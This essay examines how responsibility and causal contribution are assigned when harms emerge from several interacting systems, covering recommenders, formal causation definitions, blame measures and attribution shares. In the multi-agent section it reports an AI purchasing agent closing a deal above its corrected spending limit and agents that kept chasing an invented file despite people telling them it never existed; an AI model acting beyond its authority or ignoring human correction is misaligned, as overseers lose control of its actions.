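# Assigning responsibility for harms that emerge from several interacting AI systems

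## Why harms from several systems are hard to assign

Some harms occur only because several automated systems act on the same person or task. The systems may belong to different companies, and each may work as its designers intended. Assigning responsibility means finding out how much each system contributed to the harm, and then deciding which people or companies should answer for it. Search engines, recommenders, advertising systems and social feeds have posed this problem for years, and AI agents that companies deploy to deal with one another now pose it too.

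### A path through four systems

Suppose a woman reads about a burglary in her town and types a question about crime and immigration into a search engine. She opens a video that ranks high in the results and is sharply worded but not extreme. She follows one of the recommendations beside it, then another, to speakers who go further than the first. The next day, an ad for a book on the same theme appears next to a news article. That evening, a friend's post sharing a clip of one of those speakers appears near the top of her social feed. Six months later, she watches extremist channels most days.

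The search engine ranked pages by their estimated relevance to the words she typed, with some weight for the quality of the source. On the video site, a recommender system took over, choosing and ordering the items she saw. YouTube gives its recommender two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. The software has to infer what viewers want from signals that include likes, dislikes, "not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys. For some suggestions, the main signal is the video now playing. Long-term satisfaction is also hard to optimize. Jonathan Stray and colleagues found in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a review, that most recommenders optimized only for immediate responses, while product teams watched the longer-term results and adjusted the software.

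An advertising system usually fills each slot by auction, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid and a prediction of how likely the user is to respond. The social feed is a recommender too, but it draws largely on what friends and followed accounts have posted. It typically puts first the posts she is most likely to read, like, answer or share, and extremism is not part of its objective or those of the other systems.

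Her activity connects the systems. The search result determined which video was playing, and so which recommendations appeared. Her viewing marked her as interested in the theme to any advertising system with access to it. Her friend had found the clip in his own feed, and by sharing it he made it eligible to appear in hers. Stray and colleagues point out that this mixture of sharing by users and recommendation by software can quickly bring an item to a huge audience.

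After some weeks, she also changes what she searches for. Instead of her original question, she types a slogan she picked up from the videos, and the search engine, working properly, returns pages that use it. What the four systems showed her earlier may have helped form her interest in extremist material. But anyone who examined only her last month would see a person who looks for such material and finds it, and each company could truthfully say that it had served an interest she already had.

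### Cause, blame and payment

People who ask who is responsible for her radicalization may be asking what made a difference to it, who is to blame for it, or who must pay for it. These questions can have different answers.

A causal contribution is the difference a system made to an outcome. Software and the weather can both make such a difference, but blame requires more. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm when that person's faulty action caused it. Computers cannot meet that description, and the paper repeats a comparison with a bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting but intends nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions shared by most accounts of moral responsibility: a causal connection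 to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Two managers could approve the same change to a recommender, with the same effect on viewers, and only the one who had read a warning about it might deserve blame.

Causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability, the legal duty to pay for it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and the owner of a dangerous dog pays for its bite, because the law places the risk on them. But someone who causes harm owes nothing unless the law treats that kind of conduct as a source of liability and sets out to remedy that kind of harm. The search engine's operator in the example may therefore owe the woman nothing, even if the search engine made a real difference to what happened.

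Shares of a payment can add up to 100 percent, as they did when a jury put 70 percent of the responsibility on Meta and 30 percent on YouTube, but blame need not divide that way. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, an article on blame for illness, describes two assassins who independently shoot a mayor, where either bullet alone would have killed her. Each assassin is fully responsible. But the article adds that people often hold one party less responsible once they have identified another.

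In practice, causal fact and legal judgment are not completely separate. Broadbent (2009) argues in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry* that the law partly determines what counts as a cause in fact. The distinction is still worth keeping, because showing that anyone was at fault takes more than a measurement of what a recommender did, and a judgment against a company does not supply that measurement.

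### No size without a baseline

A causal contribution can be measured only against a baseline, the alternative situation it is compared with. In an invented example, the woman's social feed shows her 100 posts in one week, and 8 of them are extremist. If the feed had listed posts from the same accounts in chronological order, she would have seen 5 extremist posts. If it had drawn 100 posts at random from the whole platform, she would have seen 1, and with no feed she would have seen none. The feed's contribution is therefore 3, 7 or 8 extremist posts. More data about the feed will not settle which figure to use, because each is correct for a different baseline.

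The choice matters for policy because several proposed laws use the term "amplification". Stray and colleagues found that many definitions of it amount to no more than showing someone an item. Other definitions compare what someone is shown with a baseline, often the share of such content among everything available. By that measure, amplification can fall while a person sees more of the content. In the invented figures, the feed amplifies extremist posts eightfold, from 1 in 100 on the platform to 8 in 100 on her screen. If extremists now flood the platform until 4 posts in 100 are theirs, and her feed rises to 12 in 100, amplification falls to threefold even though she sees 50% more extremist posts.

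A chronological feed, with the newest post on top, is a plausible baseline for Twitter, whose designers built it around one. YouTube, Netflix, Spotify and Amazon have no equally natural baseline. Even where a chronological feed makes sense, it favors recent posts and lets in spam. It also takes as given the accounts a person follows, although earlier recommendations may have led the person to some of them.

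With four systems, the analyst must also specify what the other three are doing in the baseline. The analyst can remove the recommender and leave search, ads and feed running, or remove all four. The effects of the systems taken one at a time need not add up to their combined effect. The part of the combined effect that no system produces alone is an interaction effect, and it could be most of what happened in the woman's case.

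Nobody can observe the life a user would have led without a platform's recommendations. Stray and colleagues therefore think that a platform's effect on one individual will often be impossible to determine, though experiments on the platform may reveal effects on groups. The dispute over whether YouTube radicalizes its viewers is about groups, and it arises partly because researchers have compared the same recommender with different alternatives.

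### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Even if all the causal facts were known, it would still be difficult to hold someone responsible for the harm. Political theorists described the reason before the discussion included computers. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson named it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

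Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which she found it. Companies make software without any single person deciding everything. Within a company, separate groups write separate modules, often on top of other people's code. Finished programs depend on other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware can fail in ways that are hard to distinguish from a fault in the code. The standard example is the radiation machine Therac-25, which massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, three of whom died. The overdoses resulted from a combination of software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

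The woman's path belongs mainly to the level of programs that depend on other programs, but the four companies may not share an employer, contract or regulator. Each company can also argue that, without its system, she would have found the same material through one of the others. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He rejects it because it would clear each party in turn, leaving nobody responsible for something that several parties plainly did. His remedy is partly to describe the harm more specifically. "Environmental harm" from an oil spill may have no identifiable author, but the failure to take the usual precautions at the well does. For the four platforms, the equivalent would be to ask who approved a particular ranking change or ignored a particular warning.

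That remedy can leave responsibility fragmented. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmented responsibility describes the four platforms quite well. One team might be responsible for a badly ranked search result and another for a careless ad policy, with nobody responsible for the half year as a whole.

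The responsibility gap is a separate difficulty, and it can arise with a single machine and a single maker. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer that supplies an operating manual passes control to the operator, who can then predict what the machine will do. This no longer holds when the machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Because the elevator had changed its own parameters since delivery, its maker could not have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias argues that the maker therefore cannot justly be held responsible for it.

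Philosophers have disputed this ever since. At one end, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a proof that accountability becomes impossible under formally specified conditions. How widely the proof applies depends on how often real deployments meet those conditions. At the other end, Medsker and Virmani (2026) hold in *The accountability vacuum* that what looks like a machine's decision always carries out objectives, permissions and limits that people chose. Matthias himself allows that the elevator's maker might be responsible for selling it without properly warning of the danger.

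The responsibility gap looks narrower for a single recommender than Matthias made it. No engineer can foresee which video will appear on one woman's screen on a given evening, but Thompson requires only that an executive should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. A company with records of millions of viewers can usually learn what kind of mistake its recommender tends to make. The gap is wider when the harm comes from a combination of systems. The search company sees queries and the video company sees viewing, so the pattern that a careful executive should have foreseen may not be visible in either company's data.

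### The same structure among AI agents

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans and takes actions toward a goal. When agents from different companies pass work to one another, the messages, files and orders that one agent produces become the next agent's input.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes a company that sends a purchasing agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware. A manager authorizes the agent to spend up to $20,000. The negotiation with a seller's agent takes days, and partway through, the manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's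 dispute process. The manager's mistake, the single check and the lack of a final confirmation before the sale all contributed to the loss, while the seller's agent did nothing improper.

Errors can also grow as they pass between agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a case in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and become corrupted, and they devoted all their efforts to recovering it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Like the slogan in the woman's search box, the empty file was an earlier output that looked like independent evidence.

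In a team where one agent directs others, the directing agent has nominal authority but can see little of how the others reason, while a subordinate agent controls the action without knowing the wider context. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that neither is clearly responsible. Among people, a chain of command would settle who is responsible. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behavior. Reid and colleagues hold that some failures cannot be broken down into the failures of individual agents. In their example, many shopping agents switch to the cheapest insurer at once, the insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all move on to the next.

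Cases that involve more than one company are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of firms in mid-2026 and report that organizations rarely connect agents to one another by design. When they do, one agent usually hands the next a task with the full original request attached, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. However, consumers' own agents have begun to use companies' services. When something goes wrong between two parties, each may have a complete log of what its own agent did, but nobody can reconstruct the whole exchange without a shared way to identify agents and join the records.

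## When one system among several counts as a cause

The usual test of whether a system contributed to a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. When several systems act on the same person, the answer can be yes for each system, so none of them counts as a cause. Legal scholars, philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed other definitions of a cause, many of them to handle a case that an earlier definition got wrong.

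### The but-for test

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, finds this idea in David Hume's work of 1748 and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

Suppose a video site and a social feed each recommend the same extremist channel to a viewer, and she subscribes to it. Suppose also that she subscribes only to channels she has come across in two places. If either recommendation had been missing, she would not have subscribed, so both are but-for causes. Now suppose instead that one recommendation would have been enough. If either had been missing, she would still have subscribed because of the other. In this situation, called overdetermination, neither recommendation is a but-for cause, although nothing else led her to the channel.

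The test also fails when one system acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose she subscribes in the morning on the video site's recommendation. The feed's recommendation arrives that evening and would have persuaded her if she had not already subscribed. Most people would say that the video site caused the subscription, but without its recommendation she would still have subscribed that evening. Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later.

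Some courts deal with overdetermination by asking whether each cause was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The formal definitions of a cause are meant to be more exact than this test.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholars Hart and Honoré described another test, which Richard Wright developed as the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event passes if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that event. As *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains, the event need only be necessary for the sufficiency of that one set. It still passes if some other set would also have produced the outcome.

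When either recommendation alone was enough, the video site's recommendation is a sufficient set on its own, and removing it leaves nothing in the set. The same is true of the feed's recommendation, so both are causes. When both were needed, the only sufficient set is the pair, which is no longer sufficient if either is removed, so both are again causes. These answers seem right, although the test does not distinguish the two cases.

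The difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficient". Halpern discusses an example of Wright's in which Claire poisons a cup of tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking are just as sufficient without that condition, since Pamela dies either way. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions, since Pamela must also lack immunity to the poison and nobody must give her an antidote in time. The feed's late recommendation raises the same problem, because it looks sufficient for a subscription that had already happened.

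Halpern's remedy is to write down how the events depend on one another before asking which are causes. He restated the NESS idea this way in an earlier paper, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), and gave conditions under which it agrees with the definition he had developed with Judea Pearl.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

Halpern and Pearl represent a situation by variables and structural equations. In the recommendation example, V is 1 if the video site recommends the channel and 0 if it does not. F is defined the same way for the feed, and S is 1 if the viewer subscribes and 0 otherwise. If both recommendations are needed, the equation is S = min(V, F), so S is 1 only when V and F are both 1. If either is enough, it is S = max(V, F). Each equation works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. To find out what would have happened without the video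 site's recommendation, the analyst sets V to 0, leaves the other equations alone and recalculates S. Background factors that determine V and F stay outside the analysis and cannot be causes.

The version that Halpern and Pearl published in 2005 has three conditions:

1. The proposed cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. The analyst can find some setting of the other variables, possibly different from the actual one, in which changing the proposed cause prevents the outcome. With the proposed cause back at its actual value, the outcome must still occur, even if only some of the other variables take their altered values and any of the remaining variables keep their actual ones.
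3. No smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions. Without this rule, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause too.

When either recommendation is enough, the second condition lets the analyst imagine that the feed made no recommendation. Then she subscribes (S = 1) with the video site's recommendation and does not (S = 0) without it. Restoring the feed's recommendation does not stop her subscribing, so the video site is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the feed. When both recommendations were needed, each is a but-for cause and meets the condition without any imagined change to the other.

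The freedom to imagine changes leads to odd results elsewhere. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses an election that candidate A wins over candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Only A's voters are causes of the victory. But if the ballot also lists a candidate C, who gets no votes, B's two voters become causes as well. The analyst can now imagine eight of A's voters switching to C, after which one of B's voters could produce a tie by also switching to C.

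Halpern therefore tightened the second condition so that the analyst may hold other variables only at their actual values. When either recommendation was enough, the viewer subscribes whatever the video site does if the feed is held at 1, so neither recommendation is a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, and each is part of it. The modified definition thus distinguishes this case from the one where both recommendations were needed.

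To handle preemption, the model needs variables for which recommendation prompted her to subscribe. One variable records whether she subscribed from the video site's recommendation. Another records whether she subscribed from the feed's, which she could do only if she had not already subscribed. She never subscribed from the feed. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the video site's recommendation, she does not subscribe, so the video site is a cause. Holding facts fixed in this way does not make the feed a cause.

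| Case | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl, 2005 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Either enough | Neither | Both | Both | The two jointly |
| Video site first | Neither | Depends on what "sufficient" means | Video site | Video site |

### Degrees of responsibility

All these tests give a yes or no answer. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern added a numerical degree of responsibility. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause and 1/(1+k) for a cause, where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor alone.

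If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote would not change the winner. Five other voters would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before one more switch could change the result, so each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote was 6 to 5, no other voter has to switch first, so each majority voter has a degree of 1. In the recommendation example, the video site and the feed each have a degree of 1 if both were needed and 1/2 if either was enough.

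These degrees are not shares of responsibility, because they need not add up to 1. The six majority voters' degrees add up to 6, and those of the 11 unanimous voters add up to 11/6. Dividing a joint effect into parts that add up to the whole requires a different method, such as the Shapley value.

The measure can also be insensitive to size. Halpern imagines two voters who control blocks of 8 votes and 3 votes and may split them. Both back the winner. The smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, because it takes only one change to make the smaller block decisive: the larger voter splits 4 to 4. The degree would still be 1/2 if the blocks were 1,000 votes and 1. By the same reasoning, a tiny social feed and a moderate-sized one could each receive the same score beside a giant feed. Halpern concedes that the definition is naive and suggests alternatives, such as counting how many of the larger voter's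 possible changes would make the smaller one decisive, which gives the smaller voter 3/8 in the 8-and-3 example.

According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. Halpern also mentions later experiments in which people considered both the number of routes that would have made a person's act decisive and the length of the shortest one.

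### From cause to blame

A company can cause a harm it had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the agent considered possible. If the video site's managers thought it equally likely that both recommendations were needed and that either was enough, their degree of blame would be the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4. Blame and responsibility differ more in a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

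The definition leaves open whose beliefs to use. Halpern's example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if we use the doctor's actual beliefs, but high if we use the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient. A court may well care more about the higher figure. The same choice arises when assigning blame to a platform that never studied its own recommender.

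Beliefs are not enough either, because avoiding a harm may cost too much. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, start from a formula that Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed for a single agent:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent believed the harm to be under its action than under some alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than the action taken, or zero if it would not have cost more. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it sets how heavily cost counts. The agent's final score is the highest result across all alternatives. Suppose a platform believed that a stricter ranking rule would cut the chance of some harm from 30% to 10%, at an extra cost of 40 when N is 100. Its blameworthiness relative to that rule is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

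The formula fails when everyone expects the others to cause the harm anyway. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects that at least 10 others will, so each believes that his own restraint would make almost no difference. All of them overfish, the fish die, and each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0. Their expectations were also correct, so they can't be faulted for careless beliefs. The result is a numerical version of the excuse from alternative cause, which Thompson rejected.

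Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to ask what the group could have done by coordinating. They compare the chance of the harm as things stood with its chance after some feasible joint effort, such as installing sensors or lobbying for a legal limit on catches. The cost in their measure now includes the difficulty of organizing that effort. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is so hard that the group's blameworthiness is near 0. If they could easily have imposed fines, the group's blameworthiness is high, even if none of them wanted to. For competing platforms, the difficulties might include negotiating with rivals and respecting legal limits on sharing user data.

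In a second example, a bill needs four votes in a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could raise everyone's chances by lobbying, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000 units. On these beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.39. Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to calculate her individual blameworthiness, which is about 0.07. If changing her vote would have cost only 500, hers rises to 0.12 and the group's stays the same. If the cost is 2,000 but she believed each colleague had only a 40% chance of voting yes, the group's rises to 0.56 and hers to about 0.13, because a joint effort would have done more good.

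Not everyone accepts that group blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared some collective wrongs to a stew whose flavor comes from the combination of ingredients, not from a measurable amount of each. He would presumably reject their requirement that the individual blame figures add up to the group's. His objection does not apply to the group figure, which an investigator could report without dividing it.

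### Decisions in sequence and under uncertainty

AI agents usually take many steps, and each sees only part of what the others do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extended causal models to such settings and found that existing definitions of causation could misidentify causes there. In a standard puzzle, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because he has seen the antidote go in, and the victim survives. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the antidote caused the survival, because the victim would die if the poisoning were held fixed and the antidote removed. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added the poison, and the victim would have survived anyway. An investigator could make the same mistake by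 holding one AI agent's reply fixed while deleting the message it answered.

Rules that exclude overly abnormal imagined situations can solve this puzzle, but Triantafyllou and colleagues constructed others that such rules do not solve. Their own definition adds variables for the information each agent had when it acted. They tested it on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, including a version in which the players take 12 actions in total. In most of those games, Halpern's modified definition mishandled at least two actions in this respect, and the but-for test at least three. Correcting the errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, with the maximum total change ranging from 50% to 112% depending on the method of assigning responsibility. The researchers also prevented agents from lowering their responsibility scores by making more of the moves that would have had to be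 different for the outcome to change.

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) showed in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that a group's actions are a cause, in Halpern and Pearl's sense, exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as the model prescribes. In their example, a car with a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, and a detector signals to the driving assistant, which brakes. Switching off either the detector or the assistant would have led to a collision, so each is a but-for cause of the car's safety. The condition about everyone else matters in an example where all 100 fishermen overfish a lake, because only a group of at least 91 could have saved the fish while the rest kept overfishing.

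Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent might try to prevent a harm and fail. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. If the first car brakes, it has a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. Had both braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 12% (0.2 × 0.6), so the method divides only the remaining 88 percentage points between them. It assigns 64 to the first car and 24 to the second, because the first was better able to stop. On this view, a platform with better tools for detecting a harm would bear more responsibility for not using them.

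Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that measures based on causation and the Shapley value put more blame on whoever contributes more to the task. They study an AI system that decides a case itself when it is confident and otherwise passes it to a person. If the AI makes a mistake on a case it did not pass on, they hold both the AI and the designer of the mechanism for passing on cases responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. This may be a sensible rule for encouraging caution, but it measures failure to meet a standard rather than effect on the outcome.

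### Could the collective itself be responsible?

All these accounts assign responsibility to particular systems, companies or people, or to groups of them. The philosopher Christian List thinks a collective of AI systems might sometimes be an agent in its own right. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, he says an agent must have some representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A suitably organized collective, such as a company, can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square cannot, even if it behaves in ways none of its members intended.

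In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), List uses corporations as a template for AI responsibility. When a company causes harm and nobody inside it is individually liable, the law can still hold the company liable. List tentatively defends the view that AI systems, too, might bear responsibility under certain conditions. But he would have regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or an arrangement exists to transfer liability, or both. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, and that transferring liability fills a gap only if independent reasons already justify holding the group responsible.

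A more practical objection is that blaming the collective could let its makers escape blame. The blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes Amit Shah, a technology executive, as saying that the phrase "autonomous decision maker" enables "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds that important gaps in legal liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Giving those developers another party to blame could widen the gaps. The comparison with corporations is also weakest here, because a court can take a corporation's assets, and List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. His arrangement for transferring liability would help only if it named a person or company able to pay.

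Even if List is right, his idea may not apply to the cases where responsibility is hardest to assign. A team of agents with a common task and shared files could plausibly meet his conditions, but one company often runs the whole team and can answer for it. The search engine, recommender, ad system and social feed on the woman's path to extremism have no common goal, so they are more like the crowd.

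### Who draws the model

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, something is a cause only relative to a particular model, and somebody has to choose the model's variables, their possible values and the equations. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model best describes the world. When a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, a road engineer may focus on the sharp bend and a politician on the legal drinking age, and each can learn something useful. But when companies dispute who caused a harm, each has a reason to prefer a model in which someone else caused it.

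Adding one variable to a model can change which system counts as a cause. In the case where either recommendation would have made the viewer subscribe, we can add a variable B, which is 1 if the feed recommends the channel and the video site does not. She then subscribes if V or B is 1. This model predicts the same behavior as the original for every combination of recommendations. Yet the video site is now the only cause under every version of the definition, as Halpern shows with an equivalent example about a forest fire. The video site's lawyers could reverse the roles and write a model in which the feed is the only cause. Halpern's defense is that adding B signals an interest in whether she subscribed because of the video site. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to understand the event, but it does not tell a court which model to adopt.

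Whether a system counts as a cause can also depend on the range of values the causal model allows. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier versions of the definition, the smaller polluter is a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if the larger one could only have dumped all or nothing. In another pollution example, he suggests basing the model on the options a company really had. For a recommender, an investigator would need to know whether engineers could only switch a feature off or could also turn it down, and the company that runs the recommender holds most of that information.

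Analysts also have to decide which alternatives are too far-fetched to consider. If the doctor assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, a model that includes the hospital's 99 other doctors makes each of them a cause too, because they also failed to treat him. Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are, so that only the assigned doctor's failure counts. He admits that this gives the modeler a great deal of power, since a suitable ranking can rule out any proposed cause. Evidence about how people judge causes limits the choice somewhat. People treat what is frequent, morally right or customary as normal, and the law supplies its own standards. But a ranking based on moral rules brings a judgment about conduct into what was supposed to be a finding of fact.

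Feedback is another problem for recommenders, because the standard definitions of a cause assume that if one variable influences another, the second does not influence the first. A viewer's choices and her recommendations influence each other, so a modeler has to use separate variables for each period, such as a day or week, and decide how long each period should be.

Researchers also disagree about which definition of causation to apply once the model is fixed. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of variations and argues that testing them against intuitions about examples cannot produce a consensus. He then proposes twelve more and recommends one. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. However, he proved that any single event that is a but-for cause in a model is also a cause under all three versions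 of his and Pearl's definition, so the choice matters mainly in cases such as overdetermination and preemption.

More data would settle some disagreements about the causal model, but not all. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that when agents or their surroundings behave partly at random, several causal models can produce the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. Two experts could therefore agree on how often a recommendation leads viewers to subscribe but disagree about whether it caused a particular viewer to subscribe.

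## How to divide a joint harm into shares

Once investigators agree that several systems caused a harm, a regulator or court may want to know how much of it to assign to each. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility cannot serve as shares, because they need not add up to 1. Other methods start from the size of the joint effect and can give very different figures from the same data.

This section uses an invented example throughout. A search engine, a recommender and a social feed serve the same population. Investigators count the people per 1,000 who regularly watch harmful content, and subtract the number who would do so if none of the three systems existed. The example assumes, unrealistically, that they have observed every combination of the systems.

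| Systems running | Extra viewers of harmful content per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Search | 10 |
| Recommender | 20 |
| Feed | 10 |
| Search and recommender | 70 |
| Search and feed | 30 |
| Recommender and feed | 50 |
| All three | 140 |

### Removing a system or adding one

The simplest method is to remove one system, leave the others running, and measure how much the harm falls. Without search, the recommender and feed produce 50 extra viewers instead of 140, so search contributes 90. By the same method, the recommender contributes 140 − 30 = 110 and the feed contributes 140 − 70 = 70. These contributions add up to 270, almost twice the harm that occurred. Studies that use counterfactual bots, which copy a real user's history and then follow only the platform's recommendations, rely on a related subtraction.

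The analyst could also measure the effect of each system running alone. Search then adds 10 viewers, the recommender 20 and the feed 10. These total 40, which leaves 100 of the 140 extra viewers unassigned.

Each set of figures is correct for a different decision. A regulator who plans to shut down only the recommender should expect 110 fewer viewers of harmful content. For a regulator deciding whether to admit the recommender to a country with neither of the other systems, the relevant figure is 20. But neither set can be used to divide the total of 140 into shares.

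The totals differ because of interaction effects. Search and the recommender produce 10 and 20 extra viewers alone but 70 together, so 40 of the 70 come from the combination. The same subtraction gives 10 for search with the feed and 20 for the recommender with the feed. The separate and pair effects account for 110 of the 140 extra viewers, and the other 30 appear only when all three systems run.

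Removing search eliminates every effect it contributes to, including those it shares with other systems. Adding up the reductions from removing each system in turn therefore counts the pair effects twice and the three-way effect three times: 40 + (2 × 70) + (3 × 30) = 270. Adding up the harm each system causes alone leaves out the interaction effects.

Removing one system at a time can also assign too little responsibility. If either of two systems' recommendations would have been enough to make a viewer subscribe, removing just one changes nothing, so each system's contribution is 0, even though the viewer would not have subscribed without at least one of them.

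### Why shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same arithmetic. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a model in which a disease occurs once a set of component causes is complete. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call such a set a sufficient cause if it inevitably produces the disease and contains nothing superfluous. In one of their examples, a head injury permanently impairs a person's balance, and years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both belong to the set. If either had been absent, the hip would not have broken when it did, so the whole fracture is attributable to each.

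Rothman and Greenland apply this to invented rates of head and neck cancer, assuming that all the differences are causal. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people in the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because 6 of the 12 cases needed both habits and so count toward both shares. In the three-system example, the removal shares are 64%, 79% and 50%, or 193% in total.

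In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work might cause as much as 40% of cancers. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that far less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this argument a fallacy, whatever the true figure for work, because one case can have several causes. The percentages for all causes can therefore add up to more than 100%, with no upper limit. A video company would make the same mistake if it argued that its recommender could have caused little of a harm because search and social feeds already explained most of it.

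The size of a contribution also depends on what else is present. Rothman and Greenland describe a trait called yellow shanks, which appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds yellow corn to some of the birds and white corn to the rest, and concludes that diet is the cause. Both farmers have observed correctly. In the three-system example, the same search engine adds 10 viewers when it runs alone and 90 when the others are running.

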